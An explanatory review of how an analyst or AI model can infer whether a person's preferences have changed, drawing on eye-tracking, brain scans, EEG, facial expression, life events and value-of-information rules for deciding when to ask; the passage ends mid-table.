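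*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) used Bayes' rule to estimate how strongly brain activity indicates a particular mental process. Many researchers associate Broca's area, a region in the frontal lobe, with language, but a database of published experiments showed that other tasks activate it too. Activity there raises the probability that a task involves language from an assumed 50% to only 69%. Gaze, pupil size and facial expressions pose the same problem for an analyst inferring preferences.

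### Eyes

People tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing. They may look longer at what they like, or looking may make an option more attractive. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) modified the drift-diffusion model to include gaze. In their model, the option a person is not looking at counts for only about 30% of its value at that moment.

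Suppose two snacks are worth 3 and 2 to someone. While the person looks at the better snack, evidence in its favor builds at a rate of 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4. While they look at the other, the rate is 0.3 × 3 − 2 = −1.1. With equal attention, the average is 0.65 in favor of the better snack. If a bright new package draws 70% of the person's gaze to the other snack, the average falls to −0.05. The person now chooses almost at random, although the value they place on each snack hasn't changed. An analyst could detect the change in attention and correct for it with eye-tracking data, but not with choices and response times alone.

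Looking can also affect preference. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) alternated two faces, showing one for longer, so that participants had to keep moving their eyes between them. After six or more repetitions, participants chose the face they had looked at longer about 59% of the time. A long look may therefore cause a preference rather than indicate an existing one.

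Pupils widen with effort, surprise and arousal. In *Eye tracking and pupillometry are indicators of dissociable latent decision processes*, Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues (2014) combined gaze and pupil size with the drift-diffusion model. Longer looks at an option went with faster accumulation of evidence in its favor, regardless of its value. In difficult decisions, wider pupils went with a higher barrier, meaning that more evidence was needed before a choice. Pupil size might therefore help show whether someone has become less careful. But pupils also respond to light, so an analyst who compares a commuter's pupils in June and November would first have to rule out darker mornings as the cause of any difference.

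### Brain activity

Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, tested whether brain scans can predict choices a person has never made. They scanned people who were looking at foods without choosing between them. They then modeled how these brain responses related to the people's choices, and used the model to predict choices about other foods and by other groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible. It could be useful for new options that no one has yet had a chance to choose, but the analyst needs some real choices to calibrate the predictions.

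In an earlier study, *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007) scanned 26 people while they viewed products and prices and decided whether to buy. Brain activity just before the decision predicted it correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's ratings of the products predicted purchases much better, and adding the brain data improved those predictions only slightly.

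Brain measurements also tend to be inconsistent when repeated. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* and found an average reliability of about 0.4. In the earlier example of repeated ratings, lowering the reliability from 0.72 to 0.4 would cut the share of observed change that is real from 30% to 10%. The 0.4 average describes how consistently the measures distinguish between people, and a measure designed to follow one person might do better.

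### Brain-wave error signals

When someone sees a machine make a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second. Scalp sensors can detect it, so the person can give feedback without speaking or pressing anything. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, used this response to correct a robot that was choosing between two objects.

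Chavarriaga and Millán (2010), in *Learning from EEG Error-Related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, had people watch a cursor that was supposed to move toward a target. Their program correctly recognized 75.8% of the cursor's errors and 63.2% of its correct moves. These rates sound useful, but a machine that is usually right would get many false alarms. If it makes a mistake 20% of the time, the probability of a mistake after one error signal is

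0.2 × 0.758 / (0.2 × 0.758 + 0.8 × 0.368) ≈ 34%.

Three signals in a row about the same action would raise it to 69%, provided their errors were independent.

An error signal shows only that an outcome was not what the person expected. A coffee drinker who has switched to tea might produce one every time an assistant brings coffee, but they might react the same way to a pleasant surprise or to the wrong cup. Chavarriaga and Millán found that the signals stayed stable over periods from 50 to more than 600 days, so a program calibrated once might still work months later. But they had told participants what the cursor should do, so the experiment could not show whether the signals would follow a change in what someone wants.

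### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that emotions can be read from faces, which many companies claim their software can do. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary widely across cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation. The same facial movements can also express different emotions. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

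Suppose someone is angry on one occasion in ten, scowls 30% of the time when angry, and scowls 10% of the time otherwise, perhaps while concentrating. A scowl then raises the probability of anger from 10% to 25%. Even if the person is angry, the analyst has to find out what they are angry about. Someone who scowls while drinking tea may dislike the tea, its price or a message on their phone.

### Following one person over weeks

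None of these studies shows that a bodily signal can track a change in one person's preferences over weeks. The brain-scan studies predicted choices from brain activity recorded close to the time of the choice. The study of error signals covered long periods, but tested whether the signals stayed the same, not whether they changed with a preference. Response times have not been shown to track such a change either. The experiments with gambles had enough repetitions, but the researchers used them to infer one stable set of preferences for each person.

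A proper test would follow people who are likely to change what they want, such as those starting a new diet, and offer them the same pairs of options before and after. Researchers would record response times or bodily signals and check their conclusions against later behavior, such as what people buy with their own money. They would also need a comparison group with stable preferences, and would deliberately vary how carelessly that group chose, for example by imposing a time limit. If the method indicated a changed preference in that group too, it would be detecting only a change in behavior, which the choices already show.

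## Context and life events

Besides a person's own signals, an analyst can use context, meaning the situation in which the person chooses and what has recently happened to them. Context can show that a difference in behavior comes from a context-dependent preference, a stable preference whose content varies with the situation. It can also raise the prior probability that a preference has changed.

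The second use requires only simple arithmetic. In the tea example, the analyst started with a 10% chance of change, and one order of tea raised it to 23%. Suppose the analyst also knew that a doctor had just advised this person to cut down on caffeine, and that half the people who get this advice come to prefer tea. The starting probability would then be 50%, and the same order would raise it to 73%.

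### Separating the situation from the date

The earlier example has ten coffees on weekday mornings and ten teas on Sunday afternoons. If the ten teas had been spread at random over the twenty occasions, the chance of all of them landing on Sundays would be 1 in 184,756, so noise is a poor explanation.

Whether the preference changed depends on the order of events. If these drinks come from ten successive weeks, the person went back to coffee every Monday, and a stable preference explains everything. If all the mornings came first and the Sundays followed, the situation and the date changed together, and the analyst has to wait for another weekday morning:

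| Explanation | Order on the next weekday morning |
|---|---|
| Noise | either drink |
| Preference for tea on Sunday afternoons | coffee |
| Changed preference | tea |

An analyst may have to wait a long time for earlier circumstances to return before they can tell whether a preference has changed. A commuter who switches from the train to driving in autumn may just dislike dark platforms, and the analyst won't know until spring. Some circumstances never return. Once someone has become a parent, "prefers quiet holidays as a parent" and "has come to prefer quiet holidays" predict the same choices.

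*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this distinction to test language models. It contains 756 histories of simulated users talking to an assistant. In a third, the user wants opposite things in different situations, like a researcher who favors classical methods in papers with one colleague and computational methods with another. In another third, the user reverses a preference within the same situation. The rest contain no such conflict. Ten language models of the time had to infer what each user would want next. Less than half of what each model inferred was right, and no model recovered more than 65% of what the users wanted.

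The test was easier than real life in one respect, because each conversation involved a single relevant circumstance, which the user named at the start. An analyst usually has to guess which circumstance matters, and with few choices and many candidates, one may fit by chance. If someone chose coffee five times and tea five times, and an analyst checked 50 unrelated circumstances, each present on five of the ten occasions, the chance that at least one would separate the drinks perfectly is about 33%.

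A rule based on repetition avoids this search. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built the test histories in *PersonaMem-v3* from over a million social-media interactions. They treated isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible change, and separated lasting preferences from short-term intents, such as an interest in hotels before a trip. The rule can still misclassify a real preference that applies only at New Year as noise, because the evidence for it comes once a year.

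Assistants often apply a preference in situations where they should set it aside. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight language models on pairs of situations with the same request and the same valid preference, where one situation called for setting the preference aside. The models applied it in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. A user who corrects this mistake may appear to have changed their mind, even though their preference never covered that situation.

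### Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, have a language model guess which circumstance matters. Suppose a user twice shows a robot how to throw away a can. With a shirt on the floor, the user steers the robot straight to the bin. With a drill on the floor, the user steers around it. The instruction, "throw away the can", mentions neither object. The method then works as follows:

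1. A program looks for pairs of demonstrations whose paths differ by more than a set distance, although the instruction gives no reason for them to differ.
2. It tells the language model GPT-4 what the two scenes have in common, what differs, and that the user took different paths. It asks which preferences most likely caused this, with confidence scores that add up to 1.
3. If one proposal stands out, the robot adopts it. If none does, the robot asks the user.
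4. GPT-4 uses the preference to decide which objects and colors matter, and the robot learns from those alone.

The program decides whether a proposal stands out by calculating the entropy of the scores, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and comparing it with a threshold of 1. If GPT-4 gives 80% to "avoid electronics" and 10% to each of two others, H is 0.64 and the robot goes ahead. With five equally likely proposals, H is 1.61 and the robot asks.

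Peng and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot arm with nine hidden preferences, such as picking only ripe tomatoes. The method tended to beat a version that relied on the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. A demonstration of avoiding a drill was enough for a real robot to avoid a laptop as well.

A study with 12 people tested the questions. Participants read short background stories, such as one about having guests for dinner. In one condition, they described their preference in their own words, and in the other, they edited a list of the features that GPT-4 considered relevant. They found describing a preference much less effortful and frustrating than editing the list, and rated the resulting performance about equally. Robots trained on the descriptions also succeeded more often than robots that used GPT-4's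 best guess. But the participants had not behaved differently in two situations beforehand, so the study shows that people can easily state a preference but doesn't test whether the method correctly explains why someone's behavior varied.

The method's main weakness is that it treats every large enough difference between demonstrations as a preference. Because the prompt covers only preferences and the scores must add up to 1, a slip of the hand gets no probability. The simulations did not expose this problem because their demonstrations came from a program that made no mistakes. If 40% of the large differences between a real user's demonstrations were slips, the scores of 80%, 10% and 10% would become 48%, 6% and 6%, with 40% for a slip. H would rise from 0.64 to 1.06, and the robot would ask instead of going ahead.

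The user could also repeat the demonstration in each scene to show how much the path varies when nothing has changed. Dating the demonstrations would help too, because the program ignores their order. If a user's preference changed between Monday and Friday, GPT-4 would attribute the difference in paths to whatever objects differed between the two scenes.

### How often ratings shift after an event

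To use an event as evidence of change, an analyst needs to know how often such events change preferences. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on this by surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they expected to have in the next two weeks, chose six preferences related to it, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same preferences again.

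The main analysis covers 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. An average of 2.6 ratings moved after each of these events. Those ratings make up about 8% of all the ratings in the analysis, so the chance that any particular preference shifted is well below 17.5%.

Rating error alone would produce some of these shifts. Suppose no preference changed, errors were independent, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With a reliability of 0.72, as in the earlier example of repeated ratings, about 5% of events would still meet the criterion. With a reliability of 0.5, about 25% would, more than Li and colleagues observed.

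They also report results for other sizes of shift, which allow a further check. The last column below shows what would happen if every rating had the same amount of random error, chosen to match the second row:

| Minimum shift in two to five of the six ratings | Events observed | Events expected from equal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 87% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 46% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 4% |
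| 4 points | 6.6% | under 0.1% |

Large shifts cluster in certain events far more than they would if error were equal across events. Some events may have changed what people wanted, or some people may have answered carelessly. If participants had rated 15% of events at random both times, that alone would account for all the four-point shifts and about two-thirds of the three-point shifts. The surveys included attention checks, which should have limited such answers.

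A better check would use events that people planned and then cancelled or postponed. If the related ratings shifted nearly as often as they did for events that took place, the events had little effect. Li and colleagues excluded these cases from the main analysis and report no separate rate for them, but their released data record which events these were. The 17.5% compares ratings only two weeks apart, but participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so the data could also show how many shifts lasted. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40, so the rates may differ for other people.

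### Testing whether language models notice a change

Li and colleagues used these figures to set how often and how much preferences change in a test for AI assistants. Language models wrote six months of conversations for each of 360 imaginary users, who mention events in their lives without saying what they now prefer. For example, a restaurant owner likes to hear stories when she needs support, but after several events, including a fire at her restaurant, she would rather have a step-by-step plan. The model under test reads the whole history and has to pick the most suitable of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

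The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues had removed questions with an obvious answer by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history. If the models' errors had been spread evenly, 25% of their wrong answers would have been the outdated reply. All 25 models exceeded that rate, but only slightly, with an average of 29.2%. They were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Failing to notice a change therefore explains only a small part of their errors.

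Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% is higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 51.3% on changed preferences, but the models were tested on different sets of questions. Removing irrelevant conversations helped neither model, so finding the evidence was not their only difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra's score, so the content of the added sentence clearly mattered for that model. The same sentence about the inbox raised Gemini 4 Argon's score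 by nearly 5 points, so its gain from the stated preference is less certain.

Explicit statements do not always help this much. When Li and colleagues rewrote some of the histories so that users stated all their preferences outright, the average accuracy of the 25 models rose only from 27.0% to 27.9%. They attribute the small gain to the old preferences becoming as prominent as the new ones.

Keeping notes did not solve the problem either. The two newer models scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they wrote notes on the relevant conversations and then answered from the notes. Searching the history for relevant passages also made models less accurate, partly because a conversation about a fire doesn't mention how someone likes to receive advice. An assistant that stores only preferences may discard an event before anyone knows what it will affect.

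### Bank clients before and after the 2008 crisis

*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) studied a much larger event, the financial crisis. 666 clients of an Italian bank answered the same questions before and after it, in 2007 and in June 2009. The share who wanted no financial risk rose from 16% to 43%. The median certain sum that clients said they would accept instead of a 50% chance of €10,000 fell from €4,000 to €1,500.

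People may avoid risk after a crash even if their attitude to risk has not changed. Guiso and colleagues tested three such explanations:

| Explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Clients had lost money | The 295 clients without financial losses became just as cautious as the others |
| Their incomes were less secure | Government employees and pensioners became at least as cautious as the others |
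| They expected worse returns | Clients' caution did not rise in step with their pessimism about the stock market |

The gamble's stated odds also help rule out the third explanation. But 27% of the clients who had given their expectations for the stock market in 2007 declined to do so in 2009. These clients became especially cautious about investing, though not about the gamble, so part of the change in the investment answers may reflect uncertainty about the market.

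Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear was responsible. To test whether fear could have such a large effect, they recruited 249 students and assigned about half to watch a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. These students would accept $672 less than the others in place of the gamble. The difference was $1,132 among students who disliked horror films and $2 among the rest. The film had not changed the students' wealth or financial prospects.

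The experiment shows that fear can make people this much more cautious, but Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show fear did so among the bank's clients. Nobody had measured the clients' fear, and there was no comparison group unaffected by the crisis. Guiso and colleagues also cite a survey of British brokerage customers that found less risk-taking during the crisis but no change in measured attitudes to risk. They suggest the survey found no change in attitudes because it began in September 2008, when the crisis was already under way.

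Even if fear was the cause, it is unclear whether the clients' preferences changed in a lasting way. Someone who avoids risk when frightened and accepts it again when calm has a context-dependent preference. A third survey in calmer times could have settled this, but the euro crisis soon followed, and Guiso and colleagues say they cannot tell how long the effect lasted.

The results are also much stronger for the group than for any individual. Random errors largely cancel out across 666 people, so they cannot explain such a large average shift. But changes in the two measures of caution correlated at only 0.12, so a rise in one client's answers to either question is weak evidence that the client became more cautious.

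### How context can mislead

An analyst can infer from an event a change that never happened, especially when relying on a stereotype. The correct answers in HorizonBench carry this risk because language models decided the direction in which preferences shifted, while the human ratings determined how often and how far. To check the models' decisions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. The majority choice matched the language model's on 87% of 60 questions.

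This means that people and language models share expectations about how a fire or a diagnosis affects someone, but people who live through such events may not change in that way. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders could closely predict the reasons people gave for their judgments even when those reasons were wrong. An assistant that does well on this test may therefore be good at guessing what most people would expect but do badly for a user who reacts differently.

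Stereotypes can also lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. In the example of the doctor's advice, one order of tea raised the probability of change to 73%. Suppose the analyst then gives a language model the advice and the order, and its output is that the person now prefers tea. If the analyst treats this output like a statement from the person, the probability rises to 98%, although the output adds no new information about the person.

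Other events change what people believe or what they can do without changing their preferences. Someone who moves to another city needs new restaurants but may want the same food. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an assistant could notice, without being told, that a user had moved, and still respect the user's general tastes. Eight combinations of language model and memory system scored between 47% and 70%.

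Changes in income are harder to recognize, because they can produce the same pattern of choices that best distinguishes a changed preference from noise. A change in β could not explain why the commuter came to give cost more weight than time, but a pay cut could, because each dollar would matter more to them even if they valued a shorter journey as much as before. The analyst could look for trips on which the fare makes no difference to the commuter, such as those an employer pays for. If the commuter still picks the faster train on those trips, the pay cut is the more likely explanation.

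## When asking directly beats inferring

A pay cut and a new attitude to money can lead a commuter to make the same choices, but the commuter usually knows which one happened, so an assistant could ask. However, questions take people's time and the answers are sometimes wrong, so the assistant needs a way to decide when asking is worthwhile.

### The cost of a question and the errors in its answer

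Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a simple condition. An assistant that has seen an apparent change of preference can accept it, reject it or ask. Let p be the probability that the change is real. Accepting is then a mistake with probability 1 − p and rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so the best guess is wrong with probability e, the smaller of the two. Suppose a question costs κ, in units where one mistake costs 1, and the answer is wrong with probability ε. An assistant that asks and acts on the answer loses κ + ε on average, so it should ask whenever

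κ + ε < e.

Hossain and colleagues prove this for the problem of distinguishing a user's own updates from statements someone else planted, but the argument applies to any two explanations.

In the tea example, one order of tea raised the probability of a changed preference to 23%. The best guess is still that nothing has changed, so if a wrong conclusion counts as a loss of 1, guessing has an expected loss of 0.23. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.05 and the answer is wrong 5% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.10 and is clearly better. If the penalty is 0.20, the expected loss from asking rises to 0.25 and the assistant should guess.

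A question can be useless even if asking it doesn't burden the user. An error rate of 5% corresponds to the more reliable statement in that example, with β = 1.5. If β were really 0.5, the answer would be wrong 27% of the time, which is more often than the guess would be. Hearing "tea" would then raise the probability of a change to only 45%, so the assistant would keep serving coffee whatever the user said.

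Hossain and colleagues estimate that the penalty for delaying a reply by one question is 0.094 and that 8% of answers are wrong. Together these total 0.174, which would be just low enough to justify a question in the tea example. But they warn that their delay penalty is not on the same scale as a mistake, and the answers came from simulated users. They also acknowledge that the theorem assumes accurate answers and does not show that real answers are accurate. They define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms, so the user's answer is right almost by definition.

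### When one mistake is worse than the other

Let M be the loss from missing a real change and F the loss from recording a false one. The best guess loses the smaller of p·M and (1 − p)·F, while asking loses κ + ε·(p·M + (1 − p)·F). With p at 23% and ε at 5%, the most that a question can cost and still be worthwhile is:

| Loss from missing a change (M) | Loss from a false update (F) | Best guess | Expected loss from guessing | Highest worthwhile cost of a question |
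|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no change | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | change | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | no change | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | no change | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The second row could describe a user who may have become a vegetarian, where asking is worth considerable effort. In the third row, a false update does a lot of harm, perhaps because the assistant would cancel a subscription. Asking is barely worthwhile in that case, because the 5% of answers that are wrong would do nearly as much harm as guessing.

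*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that covers any number of explanations and actions. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best action now. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive.

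In the tests, language models supplied the probabilities and predicted the answers. The tasks ranged from guessing an animal, where success was worth 1, to diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of those alternatives stopped the questions once the model's confidence passed a threshold, which someone has to reset whenever the stakes or the penalty for asking changes.

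People follow a similar rule, though only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. When the bar had eight drinks, participants were more likely to ask a clarifying question if they could not guess what kind of drink the customer wanted. When it had only four, this uncertainty did not change how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list every drink.

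In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. Two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100. A third cabinet didn't raise it further, although it increases the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two-thirds. More serious possible mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating by only about 4 points. In that experiment, whether people were uncertain mattered much more than how uncertain they were or what was at stake.

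### Waiting for more behavior

An assistant can also wait for another order, which takes no effort from the user. In the tea example, a second order of tea would raise the probability of a change to 45%, and an order of coffee would lower it to 10%. The best guess would be "no change" in both cases, so one more order is worth nothing by itself. To become 95% sure either way, the assistant would need about nine more orders on average if the preference has changed and about four if it hasn't. Asking a question whose answer is wrong 5% of the time would immediately move the probability to 86% or 1.5%, depending on the answer.

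Waiting makes more sense when choices are less noisy or when a wrong guess does little harm in the meantime. It is also the only option when the user doesn't know the answer. Someone who has enjoyed tea for three days may not know whether they will still want it in a month.

### Answers that share the errors of the behavior

The condition assumes that errors in the answer are unrelated to errors in the behavior. In the earlier example of linked errors, people justify their latest order half the time. The answer is then wrong for 52% of people whose preference hasn't changed and 2% of those whose preference has, which is about 41% overall. Guessing is wrong only 23% of the time, so the question isn't worth asking even if asking is free.

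The same biased question becomes useful, worth up to 0.34, if missing a change is five times as bad as a false update. Without asking, the assistant would switch to tea. A reply of "coffee" can prevent that mistake, and the reply is reliable because nobody says "coffee" to justify ordering tea.

The assistant may be able to weaken the link by asking at another time. If it asks "What would you like today?" the next morning, before the user has ordered anything, the user has no order to defend.

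### CAPTURE: six responses to an apparent change

CAPTURE is also the name of the system that Hossain and colleagues built, for assistants that remember a user over several weeks. When the user says something that bears on a preference, the system chooses among six responses (the examples are illustrative):

| Response | Example of when it fits |
|---|---|
| Keep the old preference | a sarcastic "Sure, bring me a bucket of tea" |
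| Add a new preference | the user mentions oat milk for the first time |
| Narrow the old preference | "Tea in meetings, please" |
| Replace the old preference | "I've switched to tea", said again a week later |
| Hold the claim aside | "Maybe I should drink less coffee" |
| Ask the user | "Tea again, I suppose" |

Holding a claim aside is a way to wait for more evidence. The claim does not affect the assistant's replies, and the system discards it after 14 days unless something else the user says supports it.

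CAPTURE keeps stable, contextual and passing preferences in separate layers of memory, and its confidence in them fades at base rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per day, respectively. At these rates, after nine days without confirmation, a stable preference keeps 91% of its original confidence, a contextual one 41% and a passing one 1%. A learned component adjusts these figures. When the researchers let the system learn the base rates too, all three drifted toward 0.08 and the system adapted to fewer genuine changes. The system replaces a stable preference only after two confident statements in separate sessions or three in one session. The fixed rates may suit some preferences badly. For example, confidence in a preference that applies only at New Year would fade long before the next New Year.

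The system asks when its probabilities for the six responses are spread widely enough, with a threshold that allows at most one question in twelve interactions. Unlike the condition in the theorem, this threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on simulated conversations with 96 users. Some contained genuine changes of preference, and others contained sarcasm, typos or weak hints that should not have changed anything:

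| Memory system | Genuine changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replaces a preference when a new statement contradicts it | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Learns from the same labels as CAPTURE, without layers | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Training on labeled examples accounts for most of the improvement over the simpler systems. The layers seem to help mainly when a user wants different things in different situations. In those cases, CAPTURE correctly narrowed the old preference 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the system that replaces contradicted preferences.

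Asking questions made a modest difference. Without them, the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE followed fell by 3.6 percentage points. Adding questions to the system that replaces contradicted preferences raised its share from 81.5% to 82.4%. CAPTURE could not ask questions on HorizonBench, the test built around life events. There it recognized revised preferences about as well as the system that favors recent statements (0.78 against 0.79), but resolved contradictions better.

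The researchers also recruited 40 people, who each used a neutral assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After every session, participants labeled each preference the software had extracted from the conversation as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. These labels are useful because they come from the person concerned and distinguish lasting preferences from temporary and context-specific ones.

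The researchers then replayed the conversations to the different memory systems and answered each question a system asked with the participant's stored label. This guaranteed that the answers were correct, so the study doesn't measure how accurately people answer such questions mid-task. Hossain and colleagues also point out that the labels do not record whether the assistant should have asked.

### REVOIR: comparing the value of asking with the value of acting

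Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same principle to open-ended requests. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model at each step:

1. The model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. It proposes an action and rates it against each possibility. The average rating, weighted by probability and reduced by any cost to the user, is the value of acting. If the user can correct the assistant, the method adds the expected value of a second attempt after a correction and subtracts the cost of correcting.
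3. It proposes several questions and predicts how the user would answer each one under each possibility. It updates the probabilities after each predicted answer and works out how well it could then act. The average, minus the cost of the question and answer, is the value of asking.
4. It asks if the best question is worth more than acting now.

Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the user always answers correctly. If there is a 23% chance that the user now wants tea instead of coffee, bringing coffee has an expected value of 0.77. Asking subtracts 0.05 but guarantees the right drink, so its value is 0.95 and the assistant should ask.

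Now suppose the user can send the coffee back, and that doing so also costs 0.05. Bringing coffee is then worth 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.95, or about 0.99, and the assistant should not ask. The user pays for a question every time but pays for a correction only when the guess is wrong. With accurate answers, asking is better only if

cost of the question < chance of a wrong guess × cost of a correction.

In this example, the loss from a correction would have to exceed about 0.22. Some mistakes easily exceed that, such as serving meat to a vegetarian or buying a ticket the user can't return.

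When a user corrects a drink order, the assistant learns which drink they want now, but often not whether their preference has changed. An assistant that relies on corrections to get today's order right may therefore still need to ask before it updates its notes.

REVOIR also differs from methods that choose the question with the highest expected information gain. The less reliable tea question, whose answer is wrong 27% of the time, would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by about 0.11 bits, so those methods would assign it some value. But the assistant would bring coffee after either answer, so asking wouldn't improve the decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method in which the only reward is being more certain.

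On a set of ambiguous factual questions, methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR with the language model GPT-5.4-mini, and were about as accurate. In another version, users could correct a wrong answer. With a smaller model, this reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for every other method.

They then tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. That advantage seems to have come from examples of other users' preferences in the prompt. Without them, REVOIR scored 50% to 52%, about the same as always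 asking, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

Language models played the users, and their preferences never changed during a task. To detect drift, REVOIR would need to include "the preference has changed" as a possibility, with a sensible prior probability. The method also looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one, just as one more order of tea was worthless on its own although a run of them was informative.

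### Questions that pay off later

Asking wasn't worth the 0.20 loss for one drink, but the answer is also useful on later mornings. Over n mornings, guessing loses 0.23n, while asking once loses 0.20 + 0.05n. If the assistant learns nothing else in the meantime, asking is better from the second morning on. Over two mornings, asking loses 0.30 in total and guessing loses 0.46.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study this kind of question for assistants that book travel, shop and schedule meetings. In their example, asking for a user's seat preference carries a one-time penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current task will never ask, because asking produces a net loss of 0.10 on a single booking. Over four bookings, however, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty. The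 researchers therefore value a question by its total expected benefit over future tasks, minus the penalty for asking.

They tested this on simulated users with 20 tasks each. Of the unknown preferences that were worth asking about and within the limit on questions, 34.4% would not have brought enough benefit in any single task to outweigh the burden of asking. A method that looked only at the current task learned 5.1% of these, while their method learned 80.3%. For users with such preferences, the current-task method improved total utility by 1.03 over never asking, after subtracting that burden, and their method improved it by 1.29.

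Asking more questions did not always help. A reference method that knew the users' answers and future tasks learned only 44.9% of the same preferences but achieved a higher total, so Wang and colleagues' method probably asked too many questions. In the main ten-task comparison, asking about everything left users worse off than never asking. Their method's advantage over the current-task method was also small in that comparison, and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

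The simulated preferences stayed fixed, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can go out of date. Suppose there is a 20% chance before each new booking that the seat preference has changed, and that an outdated answer is useless but harmless. The total gain over the four bookings is then 0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51), or just under 0.15, which is no longer enough to justify asking. If the chance of a change is one in three or more, asking isn't justified for any number of bookings. It therefore makes little sense to ask about long-term preferences that change often, although asking what the user wants today may still be useful.

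### Matching the question to what is unknown

The best question also depends on why the assistant is uncertain. In *Vision*, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) discuss this for home assistants, offering proposals but no experiments. If an assistant's prediction rests mainly on what other people like, it should ask about a general preference, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows the general preference but not the situation, it should ask about the situation, such as whether the user is working on the screen right now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, waiting for another reading may be better than asking.

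Sometimes the assistant shouldn't ask. A user may like two options equally or decide on grounds that the assistant can't observe. If the uncertainty persists after many observations, An and colleagues suggest alternating between acceptable options or picking the one that is easiest to undo. But the assistant should first check whether the choices follow a pattern, like the earlier coffees on weekday mornings and teas on Sunday afternoons.

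Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested what kind of reply people want. Annotators in five languages read 500 dialogues and chose among replies that handled the user's known preference in different ways:

| Reply | Preference is established | Preference is uncertain | User has revised the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
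| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
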